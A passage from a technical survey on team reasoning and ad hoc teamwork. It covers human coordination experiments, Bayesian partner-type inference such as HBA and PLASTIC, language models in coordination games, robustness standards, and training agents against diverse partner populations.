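But with the payoffs used here, if non-members chose at random, members should choose high at every ω, so there would be no threshold. It is more likely that Noichl and Marx don't fix non-members' behaviour in advance when calculating the threshold. They compute the equilibria of a larger game in which the team and the two individuals are all players, and describe the switch in Hi-Lo as the point where one equilibrium disappears. If the payoffs are a for high and b for low, the equilibrium in which everyone chooses low disappears when ω passes 2b ÷ (a + b). This threshold is 2/3 for payoffs of 2 and 1,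 and 1/2 if the payoff for high is three times the payoff for low.

Team reasoners did better than classical agents when Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt were common, and worse when the Prisoner's Dilemma was common. Classical agents never risked being exploited in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they gained by defecting against team reasoners. A larger share of team reasoners raised everyone's payoffs, except that classical agents didn't benefit when all the games were Hi-Lo.

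Noichl and Marx then made the competition fairer by replacing the classical agents with individual reasoners who also had an ω. These agents still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they made the same choices as team reasoners in the other two games, and the team reasoners' advantage disappeared. Much of that advantage had therefore come from playing against opponents who couldn't learn, rather than from team reasoning itself. The individual reasoners still relied on team reasoning indirectly, because they worked out what the team would do before choosing their own best action.

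A larger share of team reasoners still raised average payoffs as long as some of the games were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Noichl and Marx therefore suggest that whether team reasoning would survive evolution depends on how selection works. Individual reasoners would probably win if success meant earning more than one's partners, but team reasoners could do well if everyone who earned more than a fixed amount survived.

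### How many people team reason?

To avoid the identification problem in Hi-Lo, Bardsley and colleagues used games like Schelling's cards, typically with four options worth 10 and one worth 9. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the 9, which is the team-optimal option. In Nottingham, subjects chose all the options about equally often, which neither team reasoning nor cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

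The researchers suspected that other games in the same sessions had influenced the results. In Amsterdam, the labels in these games encouraged subjects to look for the odd one out, which may have helped them notice the 9. If so, the results partly depended on how easily subjects could find the team's best option, and someone who wanted to team reason but missed the 9 would have looked like a non-member.

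*Focal Points Revisited* reports a test that avoids this difficulty. Each of 44 subjects chose a number from 1 to 10. If two partners chose the same number, they both won that amount, and otherwise they both lost the larger of the two numbers. A team reasoner would choose 10. The best response to a partner who picks at random is 2 or 3, because large numbers risk large losses. Of the subjects, 64% chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3.

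The same subjects also played with a partner whose number a computer picked at random. Only 6 of the 44 chose 10 in this version, compared with 28 when the partner chose freely, so the subjects weren't just attracted to the number. But only 11% chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1, which is never a good response to a random partner. Some subjects in the main game may therefore have expected random choices and responded badly to them.

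A second experiment made the team's best number harder to find. In one version, matching on 8!/7! paid its full value, while matching on any other number paid half. Across three such games, 46% to 50% of subjects chose the team's best number. These results are strong evidence against the idea that subjects best respond to partners who choose at random. They don't rule out best responding to a better prediction, because anyone who expects most people to choose 10 in the original game also does best by choosing 10.

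The most serious problem for estimating ω is how much the results vary between similar games. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, had 126 students in Trento each play 18 games. Each game had three options, and players earned something only if they chose the same one. The first two options were mirror images or identical, so players had no reliable way to agree on one of them, and the team did best if both chose the third. Here are five of the games:

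| Payoffs for matching on each option | Share choosing the third option |
|---|---|
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (8, 7) | 1.6% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (9, 8) | 5.6% |
| (10, 10), (10, 10), (9, 9) | 13.5% |
| (10, 9), (9, 10), (9, 9) | 69.0% |
| (11, 9), (9, 11), (10, 10) | 88.9% |

In all five games, team reasoning predicts that players will choose the third option, while level-k theory, a close relative of cognitive hierarchy theory, predicts that nobody who reasons strategically will. The fourth game is the second with a single payoff raised from 8 to 9, and the share of players who chose the third option rose from 5.6% to 69%. Faillo and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the team's best option if it paid both players equally, and less likely if both of the other options paid more.

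They also looked for people who team reasoned consistently and found little sign of separate types. Individuals varied only slightly more than chance would produce, and at most under 10% may have team reasoned in every game. The subjects mostly switched between the two kinds of choice depending on the payoffs.

These shares are probably a poor measure of how many people were thinking as a team. A naive team reasoner in the third game might choose a 10 without noticing that two players who do this will match only half the time. Faillo and colleagues accept that a mixture of naive and sophisticated team reasoners could explain the main patterns in their data, although it wouldn't explain some results from other experiments.

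This makes it risky to transfer an estimate of ω from one game to another. An agent that sees a partner choose the team's best option in one game learns something about how people respond to that game, but perhaps not much about the partner. Its prior would therefore have to depend on the game's payoffs as well as on the partner.

### Players who waver

Smerilli describes players who switch between the "I" and "we" frames, which is one reason a person might not have a stable type. Faillo and colleagues cite Smerilli's related suggestion that people identify with a group when they have no individual incentive to abandon the team's best plan. This condition holds in Hi-Lo but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so there even someone who has started to think as a team member may be drawn back to thinking as an individual.

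If players waver between frames, a single action is weaker evidence. Suppose a partner takes the "we" frame with some fixed probability each time they play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner cooperates when they take that frame and defects otherwise, and the agent initially considers every value of the probability equally likely. After seeing the partner cooperate once, the agent should expect cooperation next time with probability 2/3. After the partner has cooperated nine times and defected once, the probability is 10/12, or about 0.83. An agent that assumed a fixed type and no slips would have been certain that the partner team reasons after seeing them cooperate once, and could not have explained the defection.

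The Trento results fit wavering players better than fixed types, but they don't show that people waver within a game, because each subject played each game only once. A person whose frame depended entirely on the payoffs would produce the same data.

### Inferring whether a partner plans jointly

Games that last many moves provide more evidence about how a partner is reasoning. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2016) modeled games in which two players move around a grid towards their goals and can get in each other's way. Their model has two planning methods. The cooperative method treats the players as a single group agent, finds a good joint plan, and has each player do their own part. The competitive method predicts what the other player will do and chooses the best response.

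An agent using the model infers from its partner's moves which method the partner is probably using, then decides whether to cooperate or compete. Stepping aside to let someone pass, for example, makes more sense as part of a joint plan. If each of a partner's moves is twice as likely under joint planning as under the alternative, five moves raise the probability of joint planning from 0.2 to 0.89.

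The cooperative method closely resembles simple team reasoning. Using it as one of the hypotheses solves a problem from the previous section, because the programmer no longer has to guess what a team member will do. The model derives this from the team's payoffs. But unlike a circumspect protocol, the joint plan doesn't allow for the chance that the partner isn't following it. A low estimate could also still confirm itself. If two agents each expect the other to compete and therefore compete, neither will see any sign of joint planning.

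*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) describes a *Bayesian Reciprocator*, which values another player's payoff only to the extent that it believes the other player is cooperating in the same way. It infers this from play, even when every game is different, and can also learn by watching one-shot games between others. The Prisoner's Dilemma calculations above require this kind of evidence. Because the Reciprocator's willingness to help depends on its belief about the partner, it is closer to Sugden's reciprocity than to Bacharach's unconditional concern for everyone in the group.

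### Language models as partners

Many artificial partners are now language models, and it is even less clear whether their choices reflect team reasoning. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the tasks that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, none of them among today's strongest. They asked each question 90 times, changing the order of the options, and calculated how often two randomly chosen answers matched.

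The models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People drew on cultural associations, while the models tended to choose whatever seemed central among the options. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to human level or above. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on a list the researchers had shuffled.

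A high matching rate isn't good evidence of team reasoning, because models can match by having the same habits. When Aharon and colleagues also told the models to *pick* an option, with no mention of a partner, the models matched more often than people did. Their lead shrank when the instructions asked everyone to coordinate. Models from the same family also matched each other more often because their answers were less varied. Shared habits may be enough for two copies of a model to match, but they help less with a human or an unfamiliar model.

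Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT-oss models in a bargaining game where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players decide separately who should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both receive a penalty. The researchers paired the models' choices with existing data from human players. With a plain prompt, the 20-billion-parameter model earned an average of 28.5, while the human earned 18.8. The 120-billion-parameter model earned the same amount, but the human earned 32.0.

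Generous behaviour in this game is weak evidence about a model's goal, so it does little to show that the larger model cared more about the joint result. Even when the researchers told that model to be greedy, it left the human with an average of 31.5. Someone who saw only these payoffs would find it hard to tell which instruction the model had received. A designer can still use such data to predict how the model will act, and a type in HBA only needs to predict behaviour.

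## Types learned from past teammates, and partners who match none of them

Since types only have to predict behaviour, an agent can learn them from records of earlier partners. *Making Friends on the Fly*, by Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, describes a family of algorithms for this called PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation). PLASTIC relies on new partners resembling old ones. If a partner resembles none of them, an agent that reasons about types can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

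### How PLASTIC works

*PLASTIC-Model*, one of two versions of PLASTIC, learns a model of each past teammate that predicts how likely that teammate is to take each action in a given situation. When the agent joins a new team, it keeps a belief over these models. To find a good action, it simulates many possible futures, drawing one model from its belief for each simulation. This is much like HBA, except that PLASTIC-Model samples futures instead of searching the whole tree.

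*PLASTIC-Policy* is for problems that are too complex to simulate well. The agent learns a policy in advance for playing with each past team. When it joins a new team, it estimates which past team is most similar and follows the policy it learned for that team. This can require many policies. With four kinds of teammate and three places to fill, there are 20 possible teams, so the agent needs 20 policies, whereas PLASTIC-Model would need four models.

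Both versions update their beliefs in the same way. If a model gave probability P to the action that a teammate has just taken, its *loss* is 1 − P, and

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The agent then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The number η, which is at most 0.5, sets the speed of learning.

The loss is at most 1, so a single action can't multiply a model's weight by less than 1 − η. With η at 0.5, an action to which the model gave zero probability only halves its weight before rescaling. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by P, so the same action would reduce it to zero permanently. Barrett and colleagues chose the gentler rule because learned models are rarely exact. Bayes' rule could eliminate a generally accurate model after one mistake and keep another whose predictions are almost random.

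PLASTIC's gentler rule is slower to identify a partner's type when the models are right. In the earlier Hi-Lo example with always-high and random partners, three highs raised the Bayesian posterior for always-high to 0.89. PLASTIC needs eight highs to reach that level, even with η at 0.5.

The rule can also converge to a false model when a partner acts partly at random, even if the true model is in the set. This contradicts Barrett and colleagues' statement that the belief is guaranteed to converge to the true model in that case. Suppose a partner in Hi-Lo chooses high 40% of the time, and the agent has one model that predicts exactly this and another that predicts high 10% of the time. The true model gives the partner's actions an average probability of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. The false model gives them 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, so it has the lower average loss, and its weight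 approaches 1 in the long run. The agent then chooses low, which is worth 0.6 per round. With Bayes' rule, its belief would converge to the true model and it would choose high, which is worth 0.8.

### Pursuit with teammates written by students

In the pursuit task, four predators try to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid whose opposite edges connect. Barrett and colleagues replaced one predator with a PLASTIC-Model agent and counted how often the team caught the prey in 500 steps, averaging over 1,000 trials. As a baseline, they used an agent that copied its teammates, to measure how the team would have done with its original member.

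Copying is a poor strategy if the teammates are bad at the task. In tests with two kinds of hand-written teammate on a 20 × 20 grid, teams made about 15.1 and 14.5 captures when the agent knew its teammates' programs and planned around them, but only 6.1 and 2.6 when it copied them.

A harder test used 29 teams written by computer science students, whose assignment was to catch the prey quickly, with no mention of ad hoc teamwork. The agent had only four hand-written models, none of which matched these teams, but its teams averaged 13.36 captures, compared with 9.97 when it copied its teammates.

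This is surprising because the models were inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues measured the agent's knowledge of its teammates on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than treating all actions as equally likely. The four models scored 0.098. Perhaps a rough idea of where its teammates were heading was enough for the agent to predict which side of the prey they would leave open.

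Next, the agent learned a model of each student team from 50,000 steps of play. It did best when it knew the current team's actual program. It did slightly worse with a learned model of that team, worse again when it had to pick that model out from all 29, and worse still when it had only the other 28. All these differences were statistically significant. Even without the current team's model, the agent did better than copying.

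Leaving out the right model reduced the knowledge score only from 0.301 to 0.280, so the students' programs must have had a lot in common. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave the agent models of the 29 later teams and tested it with 12 teams from the previous year's class. It again did much better than copying. This result is better evidence that the method works with new partners. But both classes had the same teacher and much the same assignment, so robots from unrelated companies might differ more.

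The agent also did better when it could build an extra model from its records of past teams and 100 steps of the current team's play. Ten steps were enough to produce a useful model.

### Recognising a soccer team

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Policy on *half field offence*, a simulated soccer task in which the attackers must score within 50 seconds and before the defenders get the ball. The agent's teammates came from seven programs, six of which had finished in the top eight of an international robot soccer competition in 2013. The agent practised for 100,000 episodes with each program. In the test, it joined one of the seven at random and wasn't told which.

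One baseline, a single policy trained on data from all seven teams, scored in 38.2% of episodes with two attackers against two defenders and in 35.0% with four against five. Another baseline tried the seven specialised policies and learned which one scored most often. It needed about 1,750 episodes to match the single policy in the smaller game and 12,000 in the larger one.

PLASTIC-Policy soon did about as well as an agent that knew which team it had joined. In the larger game, it was significantly better than both baselines from the third episode. After five episodes, it ranked the correct team most likely 90% of the time. It learned this quickly because every movement by a teammate was evidence, whereas the second baseline used only whether each episode had ended in a goal.

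The agent already had a policy for each of these seven teams, although the paper's abstract calls them "previously unknown". The soccer results therefore show that PLASTIC can recognise a familiar team quickly, while the evidence that it can work with new teams comes from the pursuit experiments.

*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) extends PLASTIC-Policy to teams that differ significantly from those in the agent's library. The agent transfers what it has already learned to the new team, and the paper reports close-to-optimal behaviour from the start.

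### Later ways of identifying a partner

PLASTIC must observe the full state of the game and, in some versions, each teammate's actions. *RecBayes* removes both requirements. Its agent observes only a 5 × 5 area around itself in worlds with up to 970,200 states. A neural network with memory, trained on the agent's own past observations and actions, estimates the probability of each known combination of team and task.

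The agent then mixes the policies it has learned for these combinations, using the probabilities as weights. In the earlier Hi-Lo example, with a 0.6 chance of an always-low partner and a 0.4 chance of an always-high one, it would choose low 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.68. PLASTIC-Policy, which responds only to the more likely type, would get 0.6, and HBA would get 0.8.

*RecBayes* scores its agents on a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 is the teammate that the agent replaced. One version scored above 0.9 in 10 of 12 settings, and the other did so in 11. The scale is generous because random agents are extremely slow. In the hardest pursuit setting, the original team needed 12 steps on average and the better version needed 59, but that version scored 0.89 because a random agent needed 458. The method is also limited to known teams and tasks.

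The language model that identifies partners in *ReCollab* is GPT-5, and the game is Overcooked, in which two players prepare and serve soup. After 20 of the game's 400 steps, the program gives the model a written summary of the partner's behaviour, descriptions of five possible types, and similar examples from past games. The agent then keeps to one policy until the end. The results in three kitchens were:

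| | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct type: language model** | 92% | 77% | 96% |
| **Correct type: PLASTIC** | 81% | 69% | 58% |
| **Correct type: logistic regression** | 96% | 69% | 81% |
| **Payoff: language model** | 121 | 182 | 146 |
| **Payoff: PLASTIC** | 119 | 201 | 134 |
| **Payoff: logistic regression** | 130 | 201 | 140 |
| **Payoff: type known from the start** | 188 | 272 | 188 |

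The language model identified types more accurately than PLASTIC in all three kitchens, but its payoff was lower in one and only slightly higher in the other two. Each figure is an average of five runs, so small differences in payoff mean little. Without the past examples, the language model's accuracy fell to between 35% and 66%. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well overall as the language model.

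In Cramped Room, an agent using logistic regression identified its partner's type correctly 96% of the time but earned 31% less than an agent that knew the type from the start, so identifying the partner wasn't the main obstacle to earning more. The 20 steps of observation are only 5% of the game, too few to account for the gap directly. Perhaps playing the wrong policy early leads the pair into a bad pattern that is hard to leave. *ReCollab* gives this explanation for why longer observation periods lowered payoffs.

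### A partner who fits no type

All these methods choose the best available match, which may still be bad. Suppose an agent in repeated Hi-Lo assigns a prior of 0.5 to each of two types, always-high and random, but its partner always chooses low.

The partner's first low rules out always-high, so the posterior for random becomes 1. Later lows don't change it, because no other type is left. High is the best response to a random partner, so the agent chooses high in every round and earns nothing, although it could earn 1 per round by choosing low. Planning further ahead wouldn't help, since neither type reacts to the agent. PLASTIC's update and the sum posterior also lead the agent to keep choosing high.

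Now add an always-low type with a prior of only 0.01, and reduce the prior for random to 0.49. Each low halves the weight of random relative to always-low:

| Lows observed | Posterior for always-low | Probability of high next | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 | high |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | high |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.46 | high |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | high |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | high |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | low |

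An agent that looks one round ahead switches to low after five observations, when the probability that its partner will choose high falls below 1/3. At that point, it still assigns more probability to the partner being random.

Adding an unlikely type therefore does little harm, and it helps if a partner turns out to match that type. Even with a prior of one in a million for always-low, the agent would switch after 18 observations. PLASTIC's update delays the switch. With the 0.01 prior, the agent would need 12 observations with η at 0.5, and 65 with η at 0.1, the value used in the soccer experiment.

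The designer still has to think of the missing type, or generate enough artificial partners in training to cover it. Alternatively, the designer can include a type that learns. Suppose that instead of always-low, the agent gives a prior of 0.01 to a type whose predicted probability of high is (highs so far + 1) ÷ (rounds so far + 2). The agent then switches after nine lows. This is slower, but the same type can learn how often any other partner chooses high, as long as that frequency is fixed.

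### Finishing a task with the wrong types

Albrecht and colleagues work out when an agent can complete its task even if its types are wrong. In their analysis, the agent receives a payoff of 1 for reaching a state that ends the game and 0 otherwise. They compare it with an ideal agent that always knows its partners' present and future types.

A set of types is called *critical* if it can trap the agent in a group of states where the task is unfinished. The agent always expects its actions to complete the task, but they never do, even though other actions would. For example, suppose the task is for the agent and its partner to choose the same side once, and the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates starting with right, it will choose the wrong side forever.

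Wrong types needn't be critical. Suppose instead that the agent considers one type that always chooses right and another that repeats the pattern left, right, right. Neither is correct, but both predict that the partner will choose right in the second round, so the agent matches the partner by then.

Albrecht and colleagues prove four guarantees, each with a condition that is enough to ensure it:

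| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| If the ideal agent might finish, so might the actual agent | The types aren't critical, and every action the agent chooses really could lead to finishing |
| If the ideal agent is certain to finish, so is the actual agent | The types aren't critical, and the agent enters only states that the ideal agent might enter |
| Both have the same probability of finishing | The types aren't critical, the agent chooses only actions that the ideal agent might choose, and there is no discounting |
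| Both have the same probability of finishing within any given number of steps | There is a *probabilistic bisimulation* between the two agents' games |

A probabilistic bisimulation exists if we can sort the states into groups so that both games start in the same group, finish in the same groups, and move between groups with the same probabilities. The two agents don't have to take the same actions. Efficient programs can check for a bisimulation, but they need the partners' true types. A designer can therefore run the check in advance for partners they have thought of, but an agent facing a stranger can't.

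These guarantees cover finishing a task, not maximizing reward. Suppose the agent facing the always-low partner only needed to match once, and high brought no extra reward. Once it thought the partner was random, high and low would look equally good, so it would choose between them at random and soon match. In Hi-Lo, it gets stuck choosing high because matching on high brings a larger reward.

### Detecting that the types are wrong

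A type can have a posterior of 1 and still be wrong, if the other types fit the partner's actions even worse. Albrecht and colleagues therefore developed a separate test of whether those actions could plausibly have come from a hypothesised type.

The test scores how well the partner's actions fit the type, and also scores many action sequences generated from the type. It rejects the type if the partner's score would be very unusual among the generated ones. The test can also treat the agent's whole belief as a single type, to check whether the agent's overall predictions are right.

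The choice of score matters. Albrecht and colleagues tried three:

- The *probability ratio* divides the type's probability for the action taken by its probability for the likeliest action.
- The *probability difference* measures how far the type's probability for the action taken is from its probabilities for the actions it would typically take.
- The *frequency score* compares how often the partner took each action with how often the type would be expected to.

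They ran the test on partners whose action probabilities varied at random from step to step, in games of 10,000 steps. The test often made the right decision in nearly 100% of steps. The frequency score did very badly on its own because all such partners take each action about equally often over a long game.

With a random type in Hi-Lo, the opposite is true. The type gives both actions a probability of 1/2, so the ratio is always 1 and the difference is always 0, and neither score can distinguish an always-low partner from a random one. The frequency score can, because a random partner would choose the same option eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. This supports Albrecht and colleagues' recommendation to combine several scores.

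The test was less reliable with partners who adapted to the agent. It usually accepted correct types but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the agent's actions never led to a situation where the partner and the type would behave differently. Detection improved when the agent acted randomly. An agent that always chooses low in Hi-Lo has the same difficulty with the copier.

Albrecht and colleagues suggest that if the test keeps rejecting the agent's types, the agent could try a new set or fall back on a cautious default, such as the strategy with the best worst case.

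### Assuming the worst within each type

An agent can also build caution into its types from the start. Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, point out that people vary continuously, so no finite list of exact behaviours will cover them all. Their solution is to divide the range of possible behaviours into sections and treat each one as a type. The agent learns which section a partner is in, but assumes the worst about what the partner will do within it:

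E(aᵢ, H) = Σ over θ of Pr(θ | H) × [the lowest Q(aᵢ, aⱼ, H) over the actions aⱼ that type θ might take]

The only change from HBA is inside the brackets, where the lowest value replaces the average. Bernhard and Knoll contrast this with earlier work on "robust game theory" by Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas, which takes the worst case over all types and so does not use a posterior.

We can apply the same idea to Hi-Lo by using ranges of probabilities. Suppose a mostly-high partner chooses high with a probability between 0.6 and 1, a mostly-low partner does so with a probability between 0 and 0.4, and the posterior for mostly-high is w. At worst, high is worth 2 × 0.6w = 1.2w and low is worth 0.6(1 − w), so the robust agent should choose high if w is above 1/3. An agent that used the middle of each range would need less evidence, choosing high whenever w was above 2/9.

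Bernhard and Knoll tested their method in a simulated crossing that nine vehicles had to pass through without colliding. Each type was a range for how far ahead of or behind the agent another vehicle wanted to be. With 16 or 32 types and a symmetric range of true behaviour, the robust agent succeeded as often as a planner that knew how the other vehicles behaved. It had no collisions, while a version that averaged within each type had a few. An agent that assumed the worst-case behaviour over the whole range usually ran out of time.

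Performance declined when the range was divided into more than 16 types, which Bernhard and Knoll attribute to unstable posteriors. In a second test, where a car had to change lanes in dense traffic, the robust agent did only marginally better than the averaging version.

### Partners who adapt

PLASTIC assumes that teammates don't learn. They may react to the agent's latest action, but how they react doesn't change. Some such restriction is necessary. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy.

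A small example in Hi-Lo, constructed here to illustrate the problem, has two possible partners. Both choose high with probability 1/3 in the first round. After that:

- Partner A always chooses high if the agent started with high.
- Partner B always chooses low if the agent started with low.
- If the agent started with the other option, either partner continues to choose high with probability 1/3, which gives the agent 2/3 per round whatever it does.

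An agent that always chose high would get 2 per round with A after the first round, and an agent that always chose low would get 1 per round with B. But an agent has to make its first choice before it can tell A from B. Whatever algorithm it uses, it has at least a 50% chance of starting wrongly with at least one of these partners, and it can never recover from a wrong start. Having both partners among its types would only help it decide which risk to take.

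A and B are strange partners, because they lower their own payoffs by refusing to coordinate. A designer could reasonably assume that real partners adapt in ways that benefit themselves, but any guarantee would then hold only for partners who do.

### Three standards of robustness

No agent can do well with every partner, so we need to decide what makes an agent robust. In a single round of Hi-Lo, the partner chooses high with an unknown probability p, and the agent chooses high with probability x.

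HBA uses *expected payoff*, which averages over the agent's beliefs about p. The answer therefore depends on the prior, with the usual threshold of 1/3.

*Worst-case payoff* is the average payoff the agent can be sure of, whoever the partner is. The agent averages 2x with an always-high partner, 1 − x with an always-low partner, and something in between with any other partner. The lower of 2x and 1 − x is greatest when they are equal, at x = 1/3, and the agent then averages 2/3 whatever the partner does.

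*Regret* is the difference between what the agent gets and what it could have got if it had known p. The regret is 2 − 2x with an always-high partner and x with an always-low partner. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 2/3, where both are 2/3.

| Agent's strategy | Payoff with always-high | Payoff with always-low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always low | 0 | 1 | 2 |
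| High with probability 1/3 (best worst case) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| High with probability 2/3 (smallest maximum regret) | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last two strategies need no prior, but they favour opposite options. The worst-case agent usually chooses low because getting a payoff from low depends less on luck. The regret-minimising agent usually chooses high because missing a payoff of 2 is worse than missing a payoff of 1.

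Both standards yield less than team reasoning when the partner uses the same standard. Two worst-case agents would get 2/3 each on average and two regret-minimising agents would get 1, while two team reasoners would get 2.

Circumspect team reasoning meets only the expected-payoff standard, applied to the team's payoff instead of the individual's. The choice it recommends depends on ω and on how non-members behave, and it gives no worst-case guarantee. For example, if ω is 0.9 and non-members always choose low, members choose high, and a member who meets a non-member gets nothing.

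Circumspect team reasoning avoids the problem of a missing type in one sense, because anyone who isn't a team member is a non-member by definition. But the team can still be wrong about what non-members do. One way to deal with this is to borrow Bernhard and Knoll's method, which averages over who is a member but assumes the worst about non-members.

Suppose ω is 0.5. If members choose high, the worst case is that non-members always choose low, which gives an expected team payoff of 0.75. If members choose low, the worst case is that non-members choose high two-thirds of the time, so each player chooses high with probability 1/3 and the expected team payoff is 2/3. The cautious team should therefore choose high. But a team certain that non-members choose low should also choose low, for a payoff of 1.

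By the same calculation, high is the better choice whenever ω is above 1/3, whereas the threshold is 2/3 when non-members are sure to choose low. Choosing low is safe only if the team can count on non-members to choose it too.

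## Training one agent against a diverse population of partners

HBA and PLASTIC keep a list of types or past teams and update a belief over it during play. Many researchers now do without the explicit belief and instead train a neural network by having it play a huge number of games with a population of artificial partners. If the network has a memory and the training goes well enough, it acts like a Bayesian agent whose types are the training partners and whose prior is how often it met each of them.

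### The population as a prior

Suppose a designer has K partner policies and draws partner k with probability wₖ at the start of each game. The policies are frozen, so partners may react to what happens in a game but don't learn from one game to the next. The agent's policy π gives its action probabilities after any history. Training adjusts π to maximise the average team payoff:

J(π) = Σ over k of wₖ × (the expected total U when π plays with partner k)

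The weights are usually equal, as Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) explain in *ROTATE*.

Now take all the training games that begin with a particular history h. For a game with partner k to begin this way, the designer must draw partner k, the partner must take its actions in h, and the agent must take its own. The probability of this is

wₖ × (probability that partner k takes its actions in h) × (probability that the agent takes its actions in h)

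The last factor is the same for every partner because the agent's policy depends only on the history, so it cancels when we calculate the share of these games that involves partner k. That share is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of this product over all partners, which is the posterior from Bayes' rule. The agent can't tell these games apart, so it has to follow the same policy in all of them. Its best action is the one with the highest expected payoff under the posterior, counting later rounds. HBA makes the same calculation when it looks ahead to the end of the game and updates its belief inside the tree.

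In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether training leads networks to this solution. They used 14 small tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal policy. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were repeated choices between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. Their memories held roughly the information a Bayesian agent would need, though they also seem to have stored some unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses.

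None of these tasks involved a partner, so applying the result to ad hoc teamwork is an inference. It is a small one, because a frozen partner is part of the task from the agent's point of view. Mikulik and colleagues state two larger assumptions, that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training reaches it. Either could fail in a complex game. The argument also covers only histories that occur in training, and the agent's choices are optimal on average only if its later partners come from the same population in the same proportions.

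An agent trained this way is a benefactor rather than a circumspect team reasoner. Suppose a share ω of its training partners always choose high in Hi-Lo and the rest always choose low. The agent's threshold for choosing high in a single round is then ω = 1/3, the same as a benefactor's, rather than the team's 2/3. Training changes only the agent's policy, so unless the partners are also learning, their behaviour is taken as given, as in HBA.

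### Ten rounds of Hi-Lo

Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of Hi-Lo with each partner, and 80% of its partners always choose low while 20% always choose high. An agent without memory can't treat the two kinds of partner differently, so it does best by always choosing low. An agent with memory can copy the partner's first choice from the second round on, and only has to decide how to start:

| Agent | Total with always-high | Total with always-low | Average |
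|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, always low | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Memory, starts with low | 18 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Memory, starts with high | 20 | 9 | 11.2 |

Training will therefore favour an agent that starts with low and then copies its partner. If fewer than two-thirds of the partners were low-players, it would favour starting with high. The agent's first choice depends only on the prior, which memory makes irrelevant in later rounds.

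Now suppose the trained agent meets a partner who chooses low once and then always chooses high. No training partner did this, so J(π) doesn't depend on how the agent would respond. Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, as it did for HBA when a partner changed type. A network will still produce an action, but this argument gives us no reason to expect a good one.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The simplest source of training partners is *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play searches for the best combination of actions, much as a simple team reasoner does. When two combinations tie for best, the schema for simple team reasoning yields no conclusion, but self-play settles on one of them by chance. For example, two agents who meet in a corridor can both pass on the left or both pass on the right. An agent trained only with copies of itself may learn one of these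 and then collide with a partner who learned the other. Researchers measure this problem with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

Self-play agents trained from different random starting points can arrive at different conventions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses these differences to produce a varied set of partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 such agents and saves three versions, or *checkpoints*, of each: before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end of training. The 96 checkpoints differ in skill as well as in conventions. FCP then trains a new agent with memory to do as well as possible on average with all of them.

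Strouse and colleagues tested FCP in a version of Overcooked with five kitchens. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of held-out partner:

| Held-out partner | FCP | FCP with only the final checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The unskilled partners clearly matter, even when the held-out partner is skilled. Adding partners with different network designs to the full population did not improve results. The untrained checkpoints may help partly because they act more or less at random, which leads the agent into situations that competent partners would never create. They also make up a third of the population, which amounts to a prior of 1/3 that the partner is untrained.

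The researchers then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model of human play. Participants also preferred FCP to each of the others. In kitchens with two cooking pots, FCP used both pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

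In Hi-Lo, however, FCP would probably produce a population with no low-players. An untrained agent picks each option half the time, which makes high the better choice, so self-play pushes nearly every run towards high. At the halfway checkpoint, where two copies earn an average of 1 instead of the final 2, each chooses high with probability 2/3. High is the best response to all three checkpoints, so the new agent has no reason to learn anything else. It then earns nothing with a partner who always chooses low. The earlier agent whose only types were always-high and random failed in the same way.

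### Objectives that reward variety

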